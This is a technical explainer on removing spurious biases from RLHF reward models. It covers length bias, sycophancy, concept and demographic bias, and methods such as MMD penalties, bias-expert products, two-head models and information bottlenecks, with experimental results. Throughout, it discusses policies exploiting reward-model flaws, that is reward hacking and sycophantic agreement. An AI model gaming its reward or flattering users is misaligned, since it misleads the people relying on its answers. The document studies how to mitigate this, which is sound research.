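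An ordinary dataset contains only one of the two versions, so developers can't use it to check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that developers can check. They divided the text into the part that Z affects and the part it doesn't. If Z is formatting, the unaffected part includes the instruction about which button to press. An invariant model can use only the unaffected part, so if that part is statistically independent of Z, the model's scores must also be independent of Z. The exact form of independence depends on how the labels came about.

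### Which comes first, the text or the label

Usually a judge reads a response and then labels it, so the text causes the label. Suppose half of all responses are correct, half are long, the two are unrelated, and judges like every response that is correct or long, and no others. A model that scores only correctness gives long and short responses the same distribution of scores, so its scores are *marginally* independent of length. Among the responses that judges liked, however, every short one is correct but only half of the long ones are, so the model's scores depend on length even though the model ignores it. Penalizing that dependence would push the model away from scoring only correctness.

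Sometimes the label is set before the response is written, as in RLCD, where the instruction determined whether a response would count as better or worse. Suppose half the responses are good and half are bad, and that 80% of the good ones are long but only 20% of the bad ones. A model that scores only quality will give long responses a higher average score, since 80% of them are good. Among the good responses alone, or the bad ones alone, its scores are independent of length, which is called *conditional* independence. On such data the marginal penalty is the harmful one, because it would penalize this model even though it scores only quality.

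The general rule comes from causal graphs. Fixing the label creates an association between two variables that both have arrows leading to it. If the label instead has an arrow leading to the text and is also associated with the feature, fixing the label removes the association between text and feature that runs through it. The exception is selection, where a filter has kept or dropped examples according to both label and feature. In that case, if the feature's link to the label is purely spurious, the developer should use the conditional penalty even though judges read the text first.

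Using the wrong penalty can make a model more sensitive to the feature. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews after attaching a marker to common words such as "the", so that the marker predicted the star rating. The reviewer's opinion shapes the review, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With it, swapping the markers changed 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal penalty. In another test, a classifier had to tell whether a review was about clothing, whatever the reviewer's sentiment. The marginal penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it had been without any penalty.

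Both rules assume that the feature and the unaffected part of the text have no common cause, apart from the label when the label comes first. If they have one, the penalty discards more information than it needs to, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. For reward models, the prompt is a common cause because it influences both the length of an answer and its content.

### Equal averages can hide a bias

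Passing the independence test doesn't prove that a model is invariant. Suppose a reward model scores long answers 1 and short answers 0 on questions about code, and does the reverse on questions about cooking. If both kinds of question are equally common, half of the long answers score 1 and so do half of the short ones. Long and short answers then have the same distribution of scores, but making a long answer short, or a short one long, still changes its score.

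*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that this gap can be as large as possible. Even for a model with only two outputs, no set of independence conditions limits how often changing Z changes the output. The paper also shows that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, the only invariant function is a constant. Length affects many properties of a text, so a reward model strictly invariant to length could use few of them.

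These results apply to developers who have only ordinary data. Anyone who can rewrite a few hundred answers to code and cooking questions will see the problem immediately. The independence condition is still a useful target, because the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions more stable when Veitch and colleagues tested their models on edited texts.

### The penalty, step by step

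*Beyond Reward Hacking* applies this idea to reward models. Its penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two distributions are. The procedure for length is as follows.

1. Divide the range of lengths into M bins, and assign every response in the training batch to one.
2. Score the responses and collect the scores in each bin.
3. For each pair of bins, calculate the MMD between the two sets of scores.
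4. Add up the results, multiply the sum by a weight λ, and add it to the Bradley–Terry loss.

This is the unconditional version, which enforces marginal independence. The conditional version applies the penalty separately within the chosen and the rejected responses.

The squared MMD between scores a in one bin and scores b in another is

mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b),

where the kernel k measures how similar two scores are. The simplest choice is the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, which reduces the formula to the squared difference between the two averages. If short responses average 0.3 and long ones 1.1, the penalty is (1.1 − 0.3)² = 0.64.

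A linear kernel compares only averages. If every score in one bin is 1 and the other bin is half zeros and half twos, the linear penalty is zero. A Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), gives a penalty of 0.35 because it also responds to differences in spread and shape.

Neither kernel distinguishes a length bonus from a difference in quality. In the example, suppose the long responses are better by 0.5 on average and the remaining 0.3 is a bonus. Removing the bonus lowers the linear penalty from 0.64 to 0.25. To reduce the penalty to zero, the model has to lower the long responses' scores by another 0.5. A long answer that is as good as a short one then scores 0.5 less, so the model gives it a 38% chance of winning. At β = 0.1, policy optimization would divide its odds relative to the short answer by about 148.

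This is a realistic worry. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra tokens carry information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens in an uncorrected reward model.

### Sycophancy, or one phrase

*Beyond Reward Hacking* tested the penalty on four biases, each time starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and training a policy with PPO.

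For the sycophancy test, the researchers used 1,727 questions in which the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of cases and to the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

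| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The user's suggested answer is always correct in this template, so agreeing is right. The test therefore measures the use of a stock phrase rather than the agreement with false beliefs that Shapira and colleagues studied.

The all-or-nothing count also makes the size of the effect hard to judge, because a prompt stops counting as soon as one of its 50 responses lacks the phrase. Given the 19.78% figure, the policy could have dropped the phrase from every response on about four prompts in five, or from only one response in 50 on those prompts. Overall, the phrase could appear in anywhere from about 20% to 98% of responses, and an average rate per response would have shown where in that range the result fell.

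The advantage of the conditional penalty fits the theory, though. The researchers decided which response was correct and then added the phrase, so in this dataset the label comes before the feature. Most responses with the phrase are correct ones, and the unconditional penalty therefore also punishes the model for scoring correct answers higher. (The paper gives a more practical reason for trying the conditional version, which is that developers mainly care about whether the policy can produce chosen responses.)

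### Length, concepts and demographic groups

The length experiment used the Alpaca preference data. The researchers trained 60 policies, one for each combination of 10, 20 or 30 bins, five penalty weights from 0.1 to 100, and four KL coefficients. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, with various explicit length penalties applied during PPO. At similar lengths, the policies from the corrected reward models generally had higher win rates against the starting model.

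Each reward model also ranked 50 responses per prompt. With larger penalty weights, shorter responses ranked higher, which the paper presents as a sign of reduced length bias. But that result alone doesn't rule out a new bias toward short answers.

The third experiment measured *concept bias*, which here means using a topic as a clue to sentiment. The researchers filtered restaurant, film and shoe reviews so that every positive review in a training set was linked to one concept, such as food. The policy then classified reviews as positive or negative. The bias score is positive if the policy leans toward "positive" when the concept is present and negative if it leans the other way. The table averages the results for three concepts per dataset and ignores the sign of the bias.

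| | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, size of bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Yelp, accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB, size of bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon, size of bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Amazon, accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

(Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept.)

The conditional penalty reduced the average bias most on every dataset, but on IMDB it also made the policy much less accurate. On reviews that mention music, accuracy fell from 73.98% to 55.73%. A classifier that guesses at random also has no concept bias, so the lower bias on IMDB is weak evidence of success. The penalty may have been too strong there, since the researchers used a conditional weight of 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets. The unconditional weights ranged from 0.5 to 3. The table therefore compares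 the two penalties only at particular settings.

For discrimination, the researchers selected 35,567 examples mentioning demographic groups from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences and sorted the examples into 60 bins by age, gender and race. The test uses yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone should get priority for a kidney transplant, to estimate how much each attribute affects the decision. The prompt either states the attributes or implies race and gender through a name.

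The average effect fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from prompts with names, but the conditional penalty raised the effect of implied gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The paper gives no intervals for these estimates. According to GPT-4o's comparisons, general response quality hardly changed.

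The experiments show that the penalty can weaken a dependence that researchers have planted or can easily measure. Independent evidence is harder to find. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left the method out of its sycophancy comparison because the code is not public. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) describe such targeted corrections as often effective but ad hoc, and say they may lack formal guarantees.

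### Correlations and paired gaps

Penalizing the squared correlation between score and length in each batch is simpler than using bins and kernels. It takes one line of code but detects only linear relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though the score depends on length. With three bins, the linear MMD penalty would be 2, so it would detect this dependence.

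One advantage of correlation is that it doesn't change when all the scores are scaled down. Halving every score cuts the linear MMD penalty to a quarter, so a model can lower that penalty by moving all its scores closer together, without becoming less biased relative to its other preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss only partly counteracts this, so developers should compare the length gap with the overall spread of the scores.

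Some methods that give the bias its own model or output head also use correlation terms. ODIN uses one to separate its quality and length heads, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses one to train a second model that imitates the reward model's length bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation and reports that average rewards then barely vary across length bins (a standard deviation of 0.03).

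If the developer has rewritten pairs, the most direct penalty is the squared gap between the two versions' scores. It enforces invariance on each response, so opposite effects on code and cooking responses don't cancel out. When the gap d is small, the loss on a pair labeled as a tie is approximately 0.69 + d²/8, so a tie label is nearly equivalent to a squared-gap penalty with a weight of one-eighth. A separate penalty lets the developer choose a larger weight, but it depends just as much on accurate rewrites.

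### Setting the coefficient by hand

All these penalties work indirectly, because nobody can identify the parameter in a neural reward model that contains the length bonus. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model in which each behavior has its own visible coefficient. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, and kept 89 for their experiments. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers fitted the weights to rankings that the same language model had produced after reading the constitution.

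One item measures sycophancy, which is a much broader feature than a stock phrase. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh response, and checks whether the original response's judgment had shifted toward what the user wanted to hear. The fitted coefficient on this item was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B, and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's rankings favored sycophancy despite the constitution's instruction to avoid it, and the researchers could see this before they trained any policy.

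They tried two corrections. One is a sign constraint, which requires coefficients of zero or less for undesirable behaviors and zero or more for desirable ones. The two items for political arguments were exempt. The constraint prevents sycophancy from directly increasing the reward but does not require a penalty for it, and other items correlated with sycophancy can still carry some of the bias.

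The other correction subtracts an explicit penalty:

new reward = old reward − w × s × (sycophancy + performative independence).

Here s is the standard deviation of the old reward across the candidate responses, so w = 1 means one standard deviation per rubric point. *Performative independence* means moving away from the user's opinion to seem independent. Without the performative independence term, a policy could earn more reward by contradicting people.

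To test the penalty, the researchers chose the highest-scoring candidate response for each prompt, fine-tuned the language model on those responses, and asked it to rate texts from 1 to 5. It rated each text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to arguments. Some of the difference remained even when minimizing sycophancy took priority over everything else. The researchers attribute this partly to grading errors.

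A rubric can also block a bias that its items cannot express. One item measures whether a response treats people differently because of their demographic group, but not which group benefits. When the researchers changed job-recommendation labels to favor gender stereotypes, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, while rubric-based ones passed on very little. But the comparison favored the rubric, because the researchers fitted it to 200 of these job-recommendation pairs plus unaltered rankings from three other tasks, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models only on 400 of the pairs.

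This control also limits the reward to what the rubric covers and the grader can judge. Gaebler and colleagues warn that optimization may shift to behaviors outside the rubric. They trained their policies on a fixed pool of candidates, which gave the policies little opportunity to find such behaviors.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The effect of λ is easy to calculate for the earlier reward model that uses only length, trained on data where the longer response wins 80% of pairs. If the developer applies a linear MMD penalty with two bins, one for the longer response in each pair and one for the shorter, training settles on the bonus b that satisfies σ(b) + 2λb = 0.8.

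| λ | Length bonus | Factor on the odds of a longer answer at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | about 900 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 1.2 |

As with tie pairs, the penalty's effect weakens as the gap closes, so the bonus never reaches zero. A weight of 1 removes 90% of the bonus, but the remainder is still enough to change the policy considerably. If padding explains the whole bonus, a developer with the tolerance of 0.02 suggested earlier needs a weight near 10. But if reviewers who checked the content found that the longer answer deserved to win 60% of the time, the right gap would be 0.41 and the right weight about 0.25. The original labels can't distinguish these two cases, so the developer has to choose the weight λ using rewritten pairs and verified labels.

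A weight that works in one setup may not work in another. The MMD penalty sums over all pairs of bins. There are 45 pairs with 10 bins and 435 with 30, so the same weight λ can have a much stronger effect with more bins. More bins also leave fewer responses in each: a batch of 128 preference pairs contains 256 responses, or about nine per bin with 30 bins, and the conditional version splits those again. The best weight can also depend on model size. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), which uses a different regularizer, the best coefficient was twice as large for a 9-billion-parameter reward model as for a 2-billion-parameter one.

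In practice, the developer can train with penalty weights from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the last, and choose the smallest one that brings the score gap on unseen rewrites within tolerance. At each weight, the developer should also measure accuracy on verified pairs, separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is.

Over-penalizing has several symptoms. If accuracy falls mainly on pairs where the longer answer is better, the penalty is removing information about quality. If long and short responses have equal average scores but adding harmless padding lowers a response's score, the model has learned a bias against length. In the extreme case, the model stops distinguishing between responses at all. When Veitch and colleagues set the conditional penalty too high on MultiNLI, their classifier became perfectly invariant by giving every sentence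 pair the same label.

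## Training a second model or head to absorb the bias

Developers can have a second model supply the length bonus during training instead of penalizing the reward model for learning one. The reward model can then fit the labels without a bonus of its own, and the developers discard the second model afterwards. NLI researchers did this in 2019 with models of word overlap, and reward-model researchers have since built several versions for length.

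### Adding the two score gaps

For one preference pair, let m be the main model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Let b be the same gap for the bias expert, the model that is supposed to learn only the spurious feature. A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

σ(m)σ(b) / [σ(m)σ(b) + σ(−m)σ(−b)] = σ(m + b).

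The result is simple because multiplying the probabilities multiplies the odds, which are e^m and e^b. If the main model gives the chosen response a 60% chance and the bias expert gives it 80%, the odds are 1.5 and 4. Their product is 6, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 86%.

The training loss is −log σ(m + b), and its gradient with respect to m has size σ(−(m + b)). At the start of training, when m is about 0, this weight is 0.12 if b = 2, 0.50 if b = 0 and 0.88 if b = −2. The main model therefore learns least from pairs that the bias expert already explains. If the bias expert knows only length, the main model learns most from pairs where the shorter response won. (Mislabeled pairs of this kind also get a large weight, as they do in reweighting.)

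In the earlier data, the longer response wins 80% of pairs, so a bias expert trained on length alone learns a bonus of 1.39. If the developer freezes the expert and then trains the main model, the main model's best length bonus is zero, because σ(0 + 1.39) is already 0.8.

Training both models at once is less reliable. The loss depends only on the sum m + b, so a bonus of 0.69 in each model fits the data as well as 1.39 in one and nothing in the other. The split depends on which model learns the bonus faster.

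### A small, noisy bias expert

*Loose lips sink ships* applied the product of experts to length bias in 2023. The main model had 7 billion parameters and the bias expert had 560 million. The researchers expected a smaller model with a higher learning rate to learn simple patterns first. They also added random noise to the bias expert's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. The noise obscures a response's meaning but doesn't change its number of tokens. The two models trained together on Anthropic's human preference data, and only the main model supplied the reward for PPO.

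The formula in the paper differs from the derivation above. It gives the combined score as

softmax(log of main score + log of bias score).

Reward scores can be negative, as several averages in the paper's results are, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. If each "score" in the formula means e^score, the softmax over the two responses gives σ(m + b), as it should. But the printed loss subtracts one response's combined score from the other's and applies a second sigmoid. These combined scores are probabilities, so their difference can't exceed 1 and the loss can't fall below 0.31. The second sigmoid also changes which pairs influence training most.

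| Bias expert's gap b, with m = 0 | Gradient weight in the derivation | Gradient weight in the printed version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

In the printed version, a pair that contradicts the bias expert counts for less than a pair where b is zero, which defeats much of the method's purpose. The most likely explanation is that the notation is loose and the code adds the raw scores, but the derivation is the better basis for reimplementing the method.

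The paper's learning rates are also inconsistent. It says the bias expert's rate is typically three times the main model's, but it lists rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 1.6. In a toy version where each model has a single weight for length and both start at zero, the bonus splits in proportion to the learning rates. The main model would keep 0.35 of the 1.39 bonus at a ratio of three and 0.53 at a ratio of 1.6. At β = 0.1, these amounts multiply the odds of a longer answer by about 32 and 200. Real networks won't divide the bonus this neatly, but the ratio is worth reporting correctly.

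### What the product of experts achieved

The researchers ran PPO from three starting models and tested each on two sets of prompts. In all six cases, the corrected reward model reduced the growth in response length by 51% to 70% compared with an ordinary reward model. Growth was largest in Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, whose responses to one set of prompts became 34% longer with the ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the corrected one. Human judges gave the corrected policy a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary PPO policy, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 59.6%. Against the model from before PPO, human judges gave it 54.2%. The corrected policy won less often against that starting model than against ordinary PPO, which suggests that ordinary PPO may have made the responses slightly worse.

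Most of the length bias in the scores remained. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for the reward model based on BLOOMZ (another open language model), from 0.28 to 0.22 for the one based on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for the one based on Alpaca. *Loose lips sink ships* acknowledges that the method may only reduce the bias.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* later found that training on a product-of-experts reward model had little effect on general ability. It used PPO to train policies on that model and on an open Skywork reward model, then compared their average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. From one starting policy, the product-of-experts policy scored 63.1% and the Skywork policy 63.3%. From the other, they scored 57.9% and 56.9%. The researchers were proposing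 a rival method, so they had no special reason to tune the product of experts.

### Two heads on one model

A bias expert need not be a separate network. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave one reward model two output heads, which read the same hidden state and produce a quality score q and a length score l. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum q + l, so the two gaps add up exactly as m and b do. The difference is that ODIN explicitly trains one head to track length, by adding two terms to the loss:

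|corr(q, tokens)| − corr(l, tokens), and |w_q · w_l|.

The correlation term pushes the quality score to be unrelated to token count and the length score to rise with it. The orthogonality term pushes the two heads' weight vectors, w_q and w_l, to be perpendicular, so that they read different directions of the hidden state. Setting w_q to zero would satisfy both terms for the quality head, so ODIN normalizes the weights to rule that out. (Perpendicular weights don't guarantee unrelated scores. If two coordinates of the hidden state always have the same value, a head that reads only one of them and a head that reads only the other will give identical scores.)

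The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The rank correlations, which also detect curved relationships that consistently rise or fall, also dropped to about zero.

Accuracy on pairs where the shorter response had won rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, compared with 82.4% on pairs where the longer one had won. Some of that gap may reflect real quality, but the correlation term can also miss length bias. ODIN calculates it separately for the chosen and the rejected responses in a batch, so it never compares two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, another has answers of 300 and 400, and the longer answer was chosen both times. If both chosen answers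 score 1 and both rejected ones score 0, score doesn't vary with length within either group. Yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher, possibly because of length alone.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a version of bias correction that first centers the scores within each prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it. ODIN could do something similar by correlating the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt with their difference in length.

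The researchers trained many policies with different settings, using PPO and ReMax, an algorithm that replaces PPO's critic with the score of the policy's most likely response. They compared the best policies at each average length so that answers couldn't win just by being longer. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODIN's policies beat the baselines at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the baselines had reward clipping, a length penalty and a larger search over settings. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's when comparing policies of similar response length on 60 prompts per group. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter base model.

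### Fitting the shape of the bias

ODIN's length head learns a score that rises roughly linearly with token count. FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first learns the shape of the relationship. Its training has three stages.

1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased.
2. Train a small fitting model to predict the reward model's scores from token count alone, by maximizing the correlation between its predictions and the scores.
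3. Train the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus the size of its correlation with the fitting model's predictions. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and updating the fitting model.

The alternation matters because a reward model that no longer follows one curve may still depend on length in another way. The fitting model can fit any curve, so the penalty also covers nonlinear relationships. If the fit were perfect, the penalty would reach zero only when responses of every length had the same average score. This makes it close to a linear MMD penalty with very narrow bins, and it has the same weakness, which is that a bias within prompts can cancel out across prompts.

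The FiMi-RM paper reports tests with two base models on preference pairs from Anthropic's data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the longer response was preferred and 56.9% of pairs where the shorter one was. FiMi-RM scored 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. With Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 69.1% on pairs where the longer response was preferred and raised it from 47.6% to 66.4% on the others. Overall accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

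They then used each reward model for best-of-8 selection and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The table gives win rates against the model from before this step, judged by GPT-4 and statistically adjusted for length. The average number of tokens is in parentheses.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
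| Length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in every column. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so FiMi-RM's 1.2-point lead over ODIN in the first column could be noise, but it leads by more than 3 points in two other columns.

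The fitted curve is steep only up to about 100 tokens. Answers of 20 or 30 tokens are often incomplete, so part of this steepness may reflect real differences in quality, but FiMi-RM removes that part too.

### What the developer has to know beforehand

| Method | What absorbs the bias | What the developer must supply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, 2023 version | A small model that reads a noisy copy of the response | No measurement of the feature | The bias is easier to learn than quality |
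| ODIN | A second output head | A number for the feature in every response | The bias is roughly linear in that number |
| FiMi-RM | A small model that sees only token count | A number for the feature in every response | Average quality is the same at every length |

The product of experts seems the most attractive method for biases that are hard to measure, but its noisy embeddings limit it. To detect sycophancy, a bias expert has to compare the response with the user's opinion, and the noise obscures that information. ODIN and FiMi-RM would need a reliable detector of agreement with the user.

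### When the bias expert learns quality

Nothing in the product-of-experts loss mentions length. The bias expert learns whatever helps it predict the labels, including quality. If the bias expert is frozen, the best gap for the main model is

m = log-odds of the label − b,

so the main model doesn't learn anything that the bias expert already knows. Suppose raters prefer fluent text to garbled text 95% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.94. If the bias expert has learned this fully, the main model will score both kinds of text equally. Once the developer discards the bias expert, nothing in the reward discourages the policy from writing garbled text.

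*Loose lips sink ships* reports signs of this problem. Its bias expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 66.7% with 7.1 billion, whereas a rule that compares lengths doesn't improve with model size. Such a rule also couldn't reach 66.7% if the data resemble FiMi-RM's test set, which comes from the same source, because the longer response won only 58% of pairs there. The bias expert must have learned something besides length.

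But it doesn't seem to have taken that knowledge away from the main model, whose accuracy was 67.5% at the largest size, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary reward model. More plausibly, both models learned much the same mixture of quality and length, which the loss allows when they train together. That would also explain why the main model's correlation with length fell by only 16–24%.

The researchers also trained a policy on the bias expert alone. On one set of prompts, four of five reward models scored its responses higher than those of the policy trained on the main model, and two of those four were corrected models. Its responses were about 16% longer, so a remaining length bias could explain the higher scores. On the other set, only one of the five scored its responses higher.

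The clearest test for a length expert uses pairs of responses with almost the same number of tokens. An expert that uses only length should pick the better response about 50% of the time. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard error is 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55% would be a warning that the expert uses more than length. The developer can also replace a correct instruction in a response with a wrong one of the same length, for example by changing which button resets the router, and check that the expert's score barely changes.

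These tests show whether the bias expert has learned to detect quality. To find out whether the main model has lost information about quality, the developer should compare it with an ordinary reward model on the same equal-length pairs. A length bonus can't help either model on these pairs, so if the corrected model is less accurate, it has probably lost some of that information. The pairs should include obvious cases, such as fluent against garbled text, because a weak bias expert learns those first.

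FiMi-RM gives the bias expert only the token count, so the expert cannot learn anything that differs between responses of equal length. It can still absorb the average quality associated with length. In the 80% example, if verified labels justify a gap of 0.41, a frozen length expert would still leave the main model with no preference. Multiplying b by 0.71 before adding it to m reduces the expert's contribution to 0.98, and the main model learns the remaining 0.41.

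## Removing spurious information from the model's internal representation

A reward model's linear layer computes the score from the hidden state, so if the hidden state contained no information about length, the score couldn't depend on length, even if length correlated with the labels. Developers can reduce spurious information during training by compressing the hidden state or by training the model to make the feature hard for a classifier to detect there. They can also edit the hidden states of a finished reward model.

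### Compressing the hidden state

An information bottleneck replaces the hidden state h with a smaller, noisy code z, and the linear layer computes the score from z alone. Training tries to maximize

I(z; label) − λ × I(h; z).

I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The first term rewards a code that predicts preferences, and λ sets the penalty for each nat of information the code retains from the hidden state.

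Nobody can calculate these terms exactly for a language model, so developers optimize a bound instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* derives this bound in two steps.

1. The information in z about the label is the uncertainty about the label without z, minus the uncertainty that remains with z. No predictor's average loss can be lower than that remaining uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore gives a lower bound on I(z; label), and reducing the loss raises the bound.
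2. For each response, an encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of z, and training samples z from that normal distribution. I(h; z) is the average KL divergence between a response's distribution and the distribution of z over all responses. The latter is intractable, so developers substitute a standard normal distribution. This can only increase the average, which gives an upper bound.

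The resulting training loss is

Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (KL for the chosen response + KL for the rejected response).

For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation s, the KL term is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, which makes the coordinate pure noise, with no information about the response. A coordinate with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 has a KL term of 2.3 nats. This adds 0.002 to the loss with λ = 0.001, but 0.23 with λ = 0.1, which is a third of the loss of a model that has learned nothing. A higher λ therefore removes more detail, including detail about quality.

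### Why a bottleneck can keep the shortcut

The objective measures how well a feature predicts the label, and a spurious feature predicts the label by definition. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of pairs and the more accurate one wins 70%, because raters miss errors. Knowing which response is longer then provides 0.19 nats about the label, and knowing which is more accurate provides 0.08. Storing either fact takes 0.69 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.14 at λ = 0.2. The best representation at that λ therefore stores length and drops accuracy. It would store both if λ were low enough, so raising λ to tighten the bottleneck makes this reward model more dependent on length.

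A bottleneck is better suited to removing details that carry little information about preferences, such as a rare phrase that happened to appear in a few chosen responses. Removing them gives a policy fewer accidental features to exploit.

Miao and colleagues introduced InfoRM, a reward model with this kind of bottleneck, in 2024, and published a follow-up on detecting and reducing reward hacking in 2025. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* uses InfoRM as a baseline for its method, CausalRM. On ordinary dialogue data, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model (70.8% and 70.6%). When InfoRM was used to train a policy on mathematics with PPO, the policy's accuracy on two sets of problems fell from 66.9% to 48.0%, apparently mostly because the policy stopped putting its final answer in the required box.

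When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, InfoRM's score fell in only 29.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. The bottleneck may have been too tight. The researchers used InfoRM's recommended bottleneck weight of 0.1, which is a hundred times the weight in CausalRM, and CausalRM's accuracy declined when they raised its weight to 0.01. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using that setting on mathematics than against bottlenecks in general.

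A developer who can identify the spurious feature, such as length, can penalize information about that feature instead of information in general. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* takes this approach with a method called DIR. The objective can then distinguish length from accuracy, but the developer must estimate how much information about length remains in the representation.

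### Training against an adversary

An adversary provides such an estimate. It is a second network that tries to predict the feature, say whether a response is long, from the reward model's code. Training alternates between two goals:

- the adversary learns to predict length as well as it can;
- the encoder learns to predict preferences while making the adversary's loss as high as possible.

Developers often train the adversary and the encoder in one pass with a gradient reversal layer. The layer passes the encoder's code to the adversary unchanged, then flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The same update then improves the adversary and adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. Unlike the distribution-matching penalties on scores, this method acts on the whole code.

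If training succeeds, the adversary does no better than guessing. That doesn't prove the information is gone. By the reasoning in step 1,

I(z; length) ≥ uncertainty about length − adversary's loss.

Defeating the adversary pushes the right-hand side down to zero, but the left-hand side can stay high.

For example, suppose one coordinate of the code is 0 for short responses and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for long ones. Its average is 0 in both groups, so an adversary that applies logistic regression to the coordinate learns a weight of zero and can't distinguish long responses from short ones. Squaring the coordinate would separate them perfectly. A linear reward layer can also favor long responses by adding the coordinate to the score. If responses are otherwise equally good, long and short ones still have the same average score, but half of the long ones score above every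 short one. With equal numbers of long and short responses, best-of-16 then selects a long response 99% of the time.

The encoder can also evade the adversary by changing how it represents the feature faster than the adversary can learn to detect it. The developer should therefore freeze the finished reward model and train a new, more flexible classifier to look for the feature. Even if this classifier finds the feature, the score may not depend on it, as with the NLI models whose biases could still be detected after debiasing. To test whether changing the feature changes the score, the developer needs rewritten pairs.

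### Splitting the representation in two

CausalRM divides the hidden state between two codes. The "causal" code has 128 coordinates and is the only input to the reward layer. The "non-causal" code has 512 and is meant to hold everything irrelevant to the reward. The total loss is

preference loss + 0.001 × KL for both codes + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary's loss.

The minus sign applies to the encoder, while the adversary minimizes its own loss. The reconstruction term requires the two codes together to reproduce the hidden state, so that information excluded from the causal code is kept in the other code.

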